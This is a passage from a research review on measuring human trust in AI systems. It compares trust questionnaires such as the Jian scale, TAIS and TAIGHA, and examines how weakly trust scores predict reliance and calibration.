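Two research groups tested the Jian scale on AI in 2025. Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in the United States and excluded 15 for careless responses, leaving 1,485. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and completed the scale after each. One of the two systems behaved well and the other behaved badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

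The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed structure fits the pattern in people's answers. If trust and distrust are one dimension, people who rate a system as less dependable than others do should also rate it as correspondingly more deceptive. The researchers measured the fit with three standard indices.

| Index | Threshold for good fit | One dimension | Trust and distrust separate |
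|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

The one-dimensional model missed all three thresholds. The two-dimensional model met two but clearly missed the third, so it fits better, though still not very well. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to report trust and distrust separately instead of averaging them.

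A single trust score can be nearly the same for users with very different views of a program. Suppose a radiologist who has just received the program and has no opinion of it gives every statement a 2. Her colleague has used it for a year, trusts it on clear scans and has caught it making bad mistakes on blurred ones, so he gives the trust statements a 5 and the distrust statements a 6. Her score is 3.67 and his is 3.75, even though he knows the program far better than she does. Scharowski and colleagues make a similar point about a chatbot that writes good poems but invents scientific references, which can give a user good reason for both high trust and high distrust.

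The result could also arise because all five distrust statements in the Jian scale are negatively worded. People sometimes answer such statements differently just because of the wording, and researchers have seen similar splits in questionnaires about software usability. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that theory supports the distinction between trust and distrust. They also found that positive feelings while watching were moderately related to higher trust but only weakly related to lower distrust.

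McGrath and colleagues viewed the single score more favourably. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. Half read that the system had performed well and half that it had performed badly. In the second study, another 270 people read about systems that differed in integrity instead. The less honest phone assistant, for example, listed plans from companies that had paid for a high position, without telling the customer. In all six comparisons, the better system scored 1.6 to 2.3 points higher on the seven-point scale.

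The researchers also asked people whether they would follow the system's recommendations. Statistical models that combined the trust score with age, gender, education, general willingness to trust and the version of the story accounted for at least 70% of the variation in these intentions, and the trust score was by far the strongest predictor in most of them. This probably overstates how well the scale predicts intentions, because participants rated "I can trust the system" moments before they rated "I would follow the system's recommendation", and anyone trying to be consistent would give the two similar ratings.

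The two groups disagree more about advice than about data. McGrath and colleagues also found that the answers formed two clusters, roughly trust and distrust. They kept the single average because answers to all twelve statements were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). But a high alpha does not show that the statements measure a single attitude, because two closely related attitudes can also produce one. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the split could come from the negative wording, or that trust and distrust could both be parts of a broader attitude.

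A single score can still tell an obviously good system from an obviously bad one. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and average distrust was 2.31 and 4.81. The researchers did not calculate a single score, but these averages imply about 5.0 for the good chatbot and 2.5 for the bad one. Separate trust and distrust scores are better for finding out why a person's score is low, since lack of experience and bad experience call for different remedies.

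Neither group ran the test that Jian and colleagues had suggested. Scharowski and colleagues checked trust scores against the quality of a system shown in a video. McGrath and colleagues checked them against the quality of a described system and people's stated intentions. No participant in either study had to decide whether to take an AI's advice.

### Do trust scores predict reliance?

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) observed actual decisions by asking 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong. Some participants were told that the predictions came from an AI, and the rest that they came from other people. The AI group agreed with an average of 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones.

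Participants also completed a questionnaire about AI in general, with statements such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". In the AI group, people who rejected the negative statements more firmly had lower *d′* scores. Each extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 0.19 lower *d′*, against a group average of 0.87. Pearson and colleagues describe *d′* as the ability to tell real faces from synthetic ones, but they calculated it from how often people were right when the advice was right and wrong when the advice was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this is how often people accepted good and bad advice. People with fewer misgivings about AI were therefore somewhat worse at separating good advice from bad. The study did not measure trust in the AI that gave the advice, so it cannot show whether a trust score would have predicted reliance on it.

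Participants described their own reliance inaccurately. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only 49.7 of the 80 faces on average. Those who said they had not used it agreed with it on 43.5, compared with about 40 expected if they had ignored it completely.

In *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) directly compared trust scores with behaviour. They gave each of 385 people in Britain a description of a patient's symptoms and asked whether they would seek emergency care, see a doctor within days or wait. Participants then read advice from a language model, chose again and completed several questionnaires. The researchers measured reliance only when a participant's first choice differed from the advice, by checking whether the participant switched to the AI's recommendation.

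The Jian scale's correlation with switching was 0.26, which means the two measures share about 7% of their variation (0.26 squared). If half of the participants had switched, a correlation of this size would correspond to about 63% of the more trusting half switching, compared with 37% of the less trusting half.

Kopka and colleagues also developed ten new statements about the advice itself, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". A language model generated 60 candidates, and the researchers narrowed them down with automated tests and expert ratings. Scores on the trust statements correlated with switching at 0.37, and scores on the distrust statements at −0.19. The new trust statements correlated more strongly with switching than the Jian scale did, but the margins of error overlap (0.22 to 0.50 versus 0.10 to 0.40). Participants answered after making their final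 choice, so some may have reported more trust because they had just taken the advice.

Older research on automation found an even weaker link. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's reported trust and how much they relied on a system. The average, weighted by study size, was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but many studies were small. The 0.71 came from a study of six people that also produced a correlation of −0.16.

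*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a later review, again found a low correlation between trust and reliance across people. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance as the automation became more reliable. Trust and reliance can therefore both rise when a system improves, even though the people who trust a given system most do not rely on it much more than others do.

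*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports one of the stronger links, a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI's advice. But it also reports a negative correlation within each of its three groups, at −0.35 for people who saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, −0.17 for those who saw explanations of its verdict and −0.35 for those who saw no explanation. The overall correlation can be positive while every group's is negative only if the groups' averages differ by more than people within a group typically do. An error in the analysis is at least as likely as differences that large, so the result needs checking before anyone uses it. The same figures appear in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

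| Source | What people reported | What they did | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust on the Jian scale | Switched to the AI's advice | 0.26 |
| Kopka and colleagues | Trust in this advice | Switched to the AI's advice | 0.37 |
| Kopka and colleagues | Distrust of this advice | Switched to the AI's advice | −0.19 |
| Kopka and colleagues | General readiness to trust technology | Switched to the AI's advice | 0.09 |
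| Patton | Trust, on various scales | Relied on automation | 0.15 (average) |
| *Show me the evidence* | Trust in the AI | Agreed with the AI's advice | 0.425 overall, negative within groups |

The evidence suggests a positive but modest link between trust scores and reliance. McGrath and colleagues' models explained 70% of the variation in people's stated intentions, and no study in the table comes near that figure.

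### Why the link is weak

An average trust score describes a person's general opinion of a system, but people decide whether to rely on it case by case. The radiologist's 5.2 is the same whether the next scan is clear or blurred, although she may accept the program's mark on the first and reject it on the second. This may be why Kopka and colleagues' statements about a particular piece of advice matched behaviour more closely than the Jian scale's statements about a system. A single decision is also a noisy measure of a person's habits, since someone who takes an AI's advice nine times in ten may refuse it on the one occasion a researcher records.

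Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the task. In Patton's own experiments, participants ran a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in their own ability. Two radiologists might both give the program 5.2, but the one in her first month of practice would probably follow it more often than the one with twenty years' experience. A trust score alone would predict the same behaviour from both. Task difficulty also mattered when the differences were large enough, with people's use of automation differing between the easiest and hardest levels of the ship task.

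Some people rely on a source they do not much trust because it is easier to use than the one they prefer. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found this pattern in interviews with students, who trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI because of their experience, but relied on AI more. Social barriers discouraged the students from asking staff, and raising their trust in staff further would not remove those barriers.

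Even a score that predicted reliance perfectly would not predict *appropriate* reliance. People who trust an AI more may accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. The two users in the opening example, who each accepted 80 of an AI's 100 answers, could have given it the same trust rating.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) show in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people can rely on a model that has always been wrong. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In earlier conversations, the model had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one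 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. A questionnaire that perfectly predicted reliance without feedback would therefore have predicted people's mistakes as well as their good decisions.

The paper describes the percentages, which measure persuasion, as how often people "trust" the models. Raees and Papangelis note that other researchers call accepting advice "demonstrated trust". When trust is said to rise or fall in an experiment, the reader therefore needs to check whether participants reported an attitude or changed an answer.

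### What short scores are good for

Single scores remain popular for practical reasons. A twelve-statement questionnaire takes time, and answering it in the middle of a task may change how people treat the AI, so researchers usually wait until the end. That is too late to measure how trust fell after an error or how quickly it recovered, which requires a measure that people can complete many times.

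McGrath and colleagues built a shorter version of the Jian scale for this purpose. It keeps three statements: the person is confident in the AI, the AI is reliable, and the person can trust it. They chose statements whose ratings agreed closely with the full scale and with people's intentions, then tested the short form on new participants. It separated good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. In a study of the phone-plan assistant, the average short score was 2.66 for the poor performer and 5.22 for the good one. Among people who completed the full scale, the averages were 3.45 and 5.05.

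The short form is faster, but its three statements are all positive, so it cannot score distrust separately, and none of them concerns integrity. Even so, the less honest assistant in another study received lower scores, which shows that people's general trust does respond to dishonesty. A researcher who wants to know which aspect of a system people object to needs a scale with several named components.

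A common questionnaire also makes studies easier to compare, as long as researchers keep its wording. A positive skew matters less when comparing two versions of a system, because it should affect both in much the same way. Three statements may be enough for a developer to find out whether an update raised or lowered users' trust, but they are not enough to judge whether users rely on the system safely. Kopka and colleagues recommend that researchers also measure behaviour whenever they can.

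Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, designed a game that combines the two. Players sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand over any share of the work to an automated partner, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time, depending on the round. After every 20 shapes, the belt stops and players report their trust in the partner and in themselves. The researchers plan to express trust, reliance and the partner's ability on numerical scales with a true zero, so they can compare all three as the game goes on.

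## What do multi-factor measures of trust separate?

A multi-factor measure scores several components of trust separately. It could show, for example, that a radiologist thinks her program is accurate but cannot tell which of its marks to doubt. A single score would combine the two. Published scales have had some success in separating people's belief in an AI's competence from their judgement of its motives, and in separating trust from caution. When researchers analyse the answers, they often fail to find finer distinctions, and there is little evidence that separate scores predict reliance better than their average.

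Perceived competence, trust alignment, uncertainty recognition and transparency describe what a radiologist has to get right. They are not a validated scale, and no published questionnaire has exactly these four factors. Trust alignment could not be an ordinary questionnaire factor, because it is the match between a person's attitude and the AI's performance, and a questionnaire measures only the attitude.

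### Checking each component against the facts

A researcher could ask the radiologist to rate one statement for each component, but would need outside information to know whether her ratings were justified. The statements below are invented examples.

| Component | Statement to rate | What to check it against | Error if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | "The program finds most tumours." | The program's measured performance | She expects too much or too little of it |
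| Trust alignment | "I trust the program as much as its results deserve." | The gap between her trust and its performance | She overtrusts or distrusts it |
| Uncertainty recognition | "I can tell which marks are likely to be wrong." | Whether she doubts wrong marks more than right ones | She accepts wrong marks and rejects right ones |
| Transparency | "I understand what the program's confidence score means." | What the program discloses, and a test of her understanding | She misses a warning or misreads it |

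*Perceived competence* is a belief about how good the AI is at the task. To check whether the belief is accurate, a researcher first has to choose a measure of performance. A program that marked every scan as showing a tumour would have perfect recall (the share of tumours it finds) but very low precision (the share of its marks that are right). A radiologist who knew only its recall would greatly overestimate how good it is.

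Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared people's ratings with six performance figures, including recall and precision. They showed each of 418 people in Britain 15 AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Participants then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100.

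Ventura and colleagues divided participants into five groups and introduced the AI to each in a different way. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was 72. In four of the groups, the average estimate did not differ significantly from the AI's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. But a group's average can be accurate even when most of its members' estimates are not, and the researchers warn that the match may be a coincidence.

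*Trust alignment* is harder to measure because, as with the Jian scale, trust ratings and performance have no common unit. Ventura and colleagues put trust ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated their distance from each performance figure. This treats a trust rating of 0.7 as correct for an AI that is right 70% of the time, but participants may not have meant that when they moved the slider. The same people could also count as calibrated or miscalibrated depending on which performance figure is used. Participants' scores on a 30-statement trust questionnaire averaged 0.73 on the same scale. The average was statistically indistinguishable from the AI's recall in four of the five groups, but from the accuracy participants had seen in only one.

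Asking the radiologist how likely each mark is to be right would solve the problem of units, but it would make her trust the same as her belief about the program's accuracy. Poor trust alignment would then just be an error in perceived competence. The two components differ only if trust also includes something else, such as how willing she is to depend on the program when a mistake could harm a patient.

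Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to interpret trust scores without performance data. They surveyed 938 people who had watched a short video about either police facial recognition or payment by face. Respondents completed a trust questionnaire and chose one of seven descriptions of their trust, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers treat moderate to high trust as generally desirable and complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. That warning is reasonable because no system is perfect, but even moderate trust is too much if the system is bad.

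*Uncertainty recognition* means noticing when the AI is likely to be wrong. The two users in the opening example each accepted 80 of an AI's 100 answers. They may both have judged its competence accurately, but only one noticed which answers were wrong.

Researchers can test whether a person can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones by comparing the person's ratings of each. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports a related test, in which people judged whether an AI's stated confidence matched its accuracy. Among participants who saw an underconfident AI and received help with calibrating their trust, 76% recognised the mismatch. They noticed a general bias in the AI's confidence, which is easier than identifying which answers are wrong.

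*Transparency* is how far the AI's workings, limits and confidence are visible to the user. Questionnaires measure perceived transparency, which may be higher or lower than actual transparency. In *Human and AI Trust*, Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025) developed a 16-statement scale for medical AI. One sample statement is that the user knows what the system will do next time because they understand how it behaves. A researcher could check the answer by asking users to predict the system's output on new cases.

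*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) helps explain how transparency can fail. In its model, people judge an AI accurately only if the system offers relevant cues and makes them available, and if users detect the cues and use them properly. Suppose the program gives a mark 46% confidence. This helps the radiologist only if the program's confidence is a good guide to its errors, the screen displays the figure, she notices it, and she understands that the mark is more likely wrong than right. The hospital could not tell from a low transparency rating which of these conditions had failed.

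People can also overrate their understanding of an AI system. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, the reliability score showed how closely an image resembled the AI's training images. One prediction had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11, which meant that the AI was confident about an unfamiliar kind of image. A participant might have misread the 11 as the chance that the prediction was right. Participants rated their understanding of the system at 5.65 out of 7 on average before they began, but this rating doesn't show how many understood the reliability score.

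Researchers also need a record of what developers disclose about a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025) proposes rating how thoroughly developers have assessed and documented a system's performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability for a particular task. A hospital could compare that record with the radiologist's ratings to see whether she missed available information or the vendor never provided it.

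### What published scales measure

Most multi-factor scales include something like perceived competence. Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, for instance, measures competence along with users' understanding of a system and their familiarity with it. The shorter Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) consists of nine statements about a system's performance and how well users understand it, according to Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*.

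*Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* presents the questionnaire that Ventura and colleagues used. Its ability, transparency and vigilance subscales come closest to three of the four components above, and it also covers integrity and lack of bias. None of these scales measures trust alignment.

| Scale | Components | Items | Sample and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Körber's Trust in Automation | Competence, understanding, familiarity, developers' intentions, propensity to trust, overall trust | 19 | 2,169 adults rated generative AI, and the original structure did not reappear |
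| Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust | Performance trust (reliable, capable) and moral trust (ethical, sincere) | 16 in the first version | Other research links both kinds to overall trust, in proportions that vary across 20 AI systems |
| TOAST | Understanding, performance | 9 | 418 people in Britain answered each part consistently |
| TAIS | Ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance, global trust | 30 | 883 people took part in the first study, and analysis found a general factor and five specific ones |
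| TAIGHA | Trust, distrust | 10 | 385 people in Britain, and two factors fitted well (CFI 0.98, SRMR 0.03) |
| Human-Computer Trust Scale | Competence, benevolence, perceived risk, structural assurance | 9 | 711 and 227 people in two studies, with consistent answers (alpha 0.81 and 0.86) |
| PT-LLM-8 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability, compliance with laws | 8 | 752 people in Britain, whose answers formed one dimension |

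The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust covers moral trust, which the four components leave out. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral trust, the belief that an AI is ethical and sincere, from performance trust, the belief that it works reliably and well. An AI can be capable but deceptive, or well-intentioned but unreliable. Moral trust requires only that people judge an AI as if it could have good intentions, not that it really has them.

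How much each kind of trust matters depends on the system. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and morality was for autonomous killer drones. People may distrust these drones even if they expect them to be more efficient than soldiers. Similarly, a radiologist who believes that a vendor misuses patients' data might rate its program highly on all four components and still refuse to use it. The four components therefore help researchers study whether people follow accurate advice, but they don't cover every good reason to reject a system.

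Everett and colleagues conclude that trust has several dimensions and also varies with the system, the person and the situation. For example, they report that people trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves. The radiologist might rate her program differently when it reads her own scans than when it reads her patients' scans. A profile of scores describes her attitude to one system in one role, so a researcher can't assume that it will apply to other systems or roles.

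Kopka and colleagues object that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. A statement such as "The system is reliable" describes the system, not the person's willingness to follow its advice. The statements in the TAIGHA scale therefore concern one piece of advice, and cover both its expected results and feelings such as comfort or worry. Everett and colleagues are less concerned, because they think an assessment of performance can itself be a form of trust. The distinction matters if, for example, a radiologist thinks the program is accurate but is still unwilling to follow it, because more evidence of its accuracy may not change her behaviour.

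### Do the components hold up?

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale with confirmatory factor analysis, which starts from a proposed grouping of statements. Exploratory factor analysis instead groups statements into factors based on which ratings rise and fall together across people. If people's ratings of a program's accuracy and clarity are almost interchangeable, the analysis will put accuracy and clarity in one factor.

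Alon and colleagues gave 2,169 adults a version of Körber's questionnaire adapted for generative AI and found that the original structure did not fit the data. An exploratory analysis instead produced three factors, which they named competence and reliability, familiarity, and caution and uncertainty awareness. People with more experience of generative AI gave higher ratings for competence and familiarity, but experience was less strongly linked to caution.

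Alon and colleagues interpret the caution factor as a habit of checking the AI's answers, which can coexist with a high opinion of it. The factor is the closest published match to uncertainty recognition, but someone can be cautious about every answer without knowing which ones are wrong. Its statements are also all negatively worded. Alon and colleagues argue that it reflects more than distrust, partly because reliability was higher when they did not reverse-score those statements. However, people who tend to agree with any statement could produce the same result, so the finding still needs to be tested with positively worded statements about caution.

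Yankouskaya and colleagues found even less separation. They based their PT-LLM-8 questionnaire on a framework for testing language models and asked 752 users to rate the model they used most on eight qualities, from truthfulness to compliance with laws. The ratings formed a single dimension with high internal consistency (alpha 0.90). Most users have little evidence about how a company protects their data or complies with the law, so they may have rated these qualities based on their general impression of the model.

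People may still see the eight qualities as different despite this result. The scale has only one statement for each quality, and factor analysis needs several related statements to identify a factor, so it could not have found eight. An alpha of 0.90 across eight statements also implies that the average correlation between any two is only about 0.53. The ratings correlate enough to justify an overall score, but a user's rating for truthfulness is still a poor guide to their rating for privacy. Yankouskaya and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers look at individual answers when they need to know about a particular quality.

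Factors that are distinct in theory can be almost indistinguishable in people's answers. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-statement scale based on benevolence, integrity and competence. After allowing for measurement error, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the researchers combined them and kept competence separate. The two models fit about equally well, with a CFI of 0.957 for three factors and 0.955 for two. Similar wording probably contributed to the overlap, as one statement described the AI as caring about people's well-being and another described it as sincerely concerned about their problems.

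The evidence on whether people separate competence from trust is mixed. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), a study of AI translation, found that perceived intelligence and trust were related but distinct. They scored 0.705 on a standard measure of overlap, where values above 0.85 or 0.90 suggest that two scales measure the same thing. Trust overlapped more with how humanlike the AI seemed (0.871).

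Ventura and colleagues found much less separation. Their participants' ratings of trust correlated at 0.87 with estimated accuracy and at 0.93 with trustworthiness. The researchers concluded that people may need guidance to tell these ideas apart, and averaged the trust and trustworthiness ratings in later analyses. The translation study used several statements for each idea, while Ventura and colleagues used three similar sliders for each of 15 predictions. Repeating the same sliders may have encouraged people to give all three the same value.

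A scale can also have a general factor and specific ones at once. Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) found that the TAIS has a global trust factor behind all the answers and five narrower factors. The global factor accounted for 75% to 80% of the variation in total scores, and all the factors together for 97% to 98%, so about a fifth came from the narrower factors. A total score is a fair summary of a person's general attitude to an AI, but it hides differences in what people think of its ability or transparency.

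Factor analysis describes how answers vary across a group of people. It cannot show whether anyone's beliefs are true, and its results depend on which systems people rated. Suppose a hospital tests two programs, one accurate and clearly explained, the other inaccurate and poorly explained. Ratings of competence and transparency will rise and fall together because the programs differ in both ways. If the hospital adds an accurate program that explains nothing, the ratings may separate into two factors, even though the questionnaire is the same.

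### The same average, different risks

Suppose two radiologists rate their program from 1 to 7 on each of the four components.

| Component | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence | 7 | 5 |
| Trust alignment (self-rated) | 3 | 5 |
| Uncertainty recognition (self-rated) | 3 | 5 |
| Perceived transparency | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Radiologist A thinks the program is excellent and easy to understand, but doubts that she could spot its mistakes or that she trusts it the right amount. If the program explains a wrong mark clearly, she may accept the mark because nothing warns her to look more closely. Radiologist B has a moderate opinion of the program and moderate confidence in his ability to judge it. He may catch some errors that she would miss, but also reject some correct marks that she would accept.

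These guesses about behaviour could be wrong. Radiologist A knows that she has trouble spotting mistakes, so she might ask a colleague to review every mark. Radiologist B might be overconfident in rating himself 5 for uncertainty recognition, since a self-rating doesn't test the ability. Still, the profile gives a hospital more to investigate than the average does. The hospital could test Radiologist A on some of the program's past errors and ask Radiologist B why his opinion of the program is only moderate.

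The average has a more serious problem, because a higher rating is not always better. More uncertainty recognition is an improvement for anyone, but the right level of perceived competence depends on how good the program is. If the program is poor, Radiologist A's 7 is too high, yet it raises her average. The Human-Computer Trust Scale has a similar problem. Researchers average responses to its statements about competence, benevolence, risk and legal or technical safeguards into one trust score, so two people could get the same score when one doubts the technology and the other doubts the safeguards.

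Researchers can instead look for groups of people with similar patterns of scores. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) did this after developing a four-dimensional trust scale with 1,546 people in an exploratory sample and 1,426 in a confirmatory one. Such an analysis could show whether Radiologist A's pattern is common, but researchers would also need to record people's decisions to show that those who share the pattern accept more wrong advice.

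### Testing whether a profile predicts behaviour

Few of these scales have been tested against reliance. Kopka and colleagues did compare one with people's decisions to switch, but they reported only trust and distrust scores and did not test the four components. A scale can also produce consistent answers without predicting other measures well. An older scale by Madsen and Gregor measures five factors, including perceived competence and understanding, with five statements each. Larasati and colleagues report that its answers were highly consistent, but that its scores were poorly related to the outside measure chosen to check them.

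*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a scale by Hou and colleagues that comes closer to measuring behaviour. It divides people's use of AI in problem solving into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. The researchers tested it on large samples, including 1,173 responses from a second activity. But the scale still relies on self-reports, and participants in Pearson and colleagues' study of real and computer-generated faces described their reliance inaccurately.

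Ventura and colleagues' results also suggest that a questionnaire about a whole system may miss what happens in particular cases. Their participants saw one of five sets of predictions, which differed in how often the AI was right. The set explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings for individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in TAIS scores afterwards. Participants' background characteristics explained about 16% of the variation in TAIS scores, though only their general readiness to trust AI was a reliable predictor. The researchers analysed the total TAIS score, so the subscales could still be linked to performance. They did not ask participants to accept or reject the predictions, so the study cannot show which ratings would have predicted reliance.

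A direct test would measure the four components first and then put participants through a two-stage advice experiment. If the components are useful, they should predict different things:

- People with higher perceived competence should switch to the AI's answer more often when they disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong.
- People with better uncertainty recognition should have a higher *d′* over the disagreements.
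- People who correctly understand the AI's confidence score should respond to changes in it, as long as the score is informative.
- People whose trust exceeds the AI's performance should accept more wrong advice than people whose trust matches it, even if the two groups are equally skilled at the task.

The researchers would also need to show that the four scores together predict new participants' decisions better than the average of the scores does. A model with four scores will nearly always fit the original data at least as well as a model with one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Comparing the models on people whose data the researchers didn't use to build them would remove that advantage.

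To show that improving a component changes behaviour, researchers would have to alter one component at a time, because even a successful prediction would not show this. For example, they could tell all participants the program's overall accuracy but teach only half of them which kinds of scan it misreads. If the training raised uncertainty recognition and *d′* but left perceived competence unchanged, that would be good evidence that the two components are separate and that uncertainty recognition affects decisions.

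*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) uses part of this design. The researchers randomly varied whether people saw cues that an AI assistant had many functions and whether they saw an explanation, then estimated the effect of each on six outcomes, including perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Adding decisions with known right answers would show whether a change in one component of trust also changed reliance.

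An intervention can affect a component of trust in an unexpected direction. In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, one group learned that blurring or rotating an image of a lesion could change the AI's prediction, and saw examples of a confident and an unconfident prediction. On average, this group's trust in individual predictions was about 6 points out of 100 higher than in a group that saw no examples. Participants may have given the AI credit for being open about its weaknesses. If so, greater transparency raised trust without any improvement in performance.

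## Can people report whether their own trust is calibrated?

Some researchers ask people directly whether their trust in an AI matches how well it performs. The answers measure *self-assessed calibration*, which is how sure people are that they trust the AI the right amount. They don't show whether people are correct, because that also depends on the AI's performance, which users often don't know.

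Suppose an AI answers 60% of questions correctly. Anna trusts it as if it were right 90% of the time, and Ben as if it were right 60% of the time. When a researcher asks whether their trust matches the AI's performance, both say yes, although Anna overestimates its accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the developer then replaced the AI with one that was right 90% of the time, and Anna and Ben kept trusting it as much as before, Anna would become calibrated and Ben would trust the AI too little.

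People who are asked whether their trust in an AI is calibrated can only compare that trust with their own impression of the AI's accuracy. That impression is probably the main reason they trust the AI, so the two will nearly always match.

People's reports about their own trust are more informative when they have good evidence of the system's accuracy. A radiologist who has checked 200 of her program's marks against biopsy results can judge her own trust fairly well. Many users have no such evidence, like the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment who never learned the correct answers. A researcher who sees only the radiologist's rating cannot tell her from a colleague who is guessing.

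Ben could also be right by luck. Benk and Sokol note that automation researchers consider trust calibrated when the system's trustworthiness *causes* it, which is stricter than requiring the two to match. A researcher testing for this would have to change the AI's performance and see whether Ben's trust changed too.

### A survey of self-assessed calibration

Rehman (2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea for *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*. Each person chose an AI system they had used and rated 24 statements from 1 to 5, three on each of eight topics. The topics included how accurate the AI seemed, how much they trusted it, how well calibrated their trust was and how much they relied on it. Rehman did not measure any system's performance or record what kind of system each person had chosen, so nobody can check the ratings against how well the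 systems performed.

Rehman tested whether the ratings fitted a chain of predictions. People who find an AI more explainable and transparent should feel that they understand it better. Those who feel they understand it better and see it as more accurate should trust it more. People with more trust should rate that trust as better calibrated, and those who give higher calibration ratings should report relying on the AI more. A path coefficient measures the strength of each link. A coefficient of 0.6 means that people one standard deviation higher on one rating are, on average, 0.6 standard deviations higher on the next, with any other ratings in that step held constant.

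| Link between ratings | Path coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explainability → understanding | 0.349 |
| Transparency → understanding | 0.297 |
| Understanding → trust | 0.388 |
| Perceived accuracy → trust | 0.492 |
| Trust → self-assessed calibration | 0.631 |
| Self-assessed calibration → reliance | 0.600 |

People who trusted their AI more were more confident that their trust was calibrated, and people with more of that confidence reported relying on the AI more. Explainability was only weakly linked to reliance indirectly, with the four coefficients along the path multiplying to 0.051. The link between explainability and understanding was more than three times as strong among people who rated their knowledge of AI as high as among those who rated it as low.

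Rehman suggests another explanation for the link between trust and self-assessed calibration. People who trust a system may feel sure of their trust even when it is excessive, as Anna would. The survey cannot rule out this explanation, and several of its details make it plausible.

Self-assessed calibration correlated more strongly with trust (0.631) than with understanding of the system (0.370) or general knowledge of AI (0.291). This casts some doubt on whether the ratings reflect a real ability to judge an AI, since such ratings should be closely related to how well people understand the system. The comparison is only suggestive because understanding and knowledge were also self-rated.

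Someone who knows their AI performs poorly should report low trust, little reliance and good calibration. Such people would weaken the correlation between trust and self-assessed calibration. Rehman's sample may have included few of them, because participants rated a system they had chosen and already knew.

The questionnaire may have strengthened the links. Rehman reverse-scored none of the statements, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have scored high on every topic. One of the three calibration statements was "I rely on the system appropriately", which overlaps with reliance. Statistical checks indicated that people distinguished between trust, calibration and reliance, but those checks cannot show that anyone's trust was actually calibrated.

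The causal order is also uncertain. Rehman collected all the ratings at once, and people who use an AI every day may come to believe their trust in it is justified. Self-assessed calibration is the only direct predictor of reliance in the model, so the coefficient of 0.600 is an ordinary correlation and would be the same if reliance came first.

### Ways to compare trust with performance

To find out whether a person's trust is calibrated, a researcher has to take the AI's performance into account. Wischnewski and colleagues found that most studies do this by comparing people's trust in a reliable system with their trust in an unreliable one. If people trust the reliable system more, they have noticed the difference, but they could still trust both too much. For example, someone might expect an 80% accurate system to be right 95% of the time and a 50% accurate system to be right 75% of the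 time.

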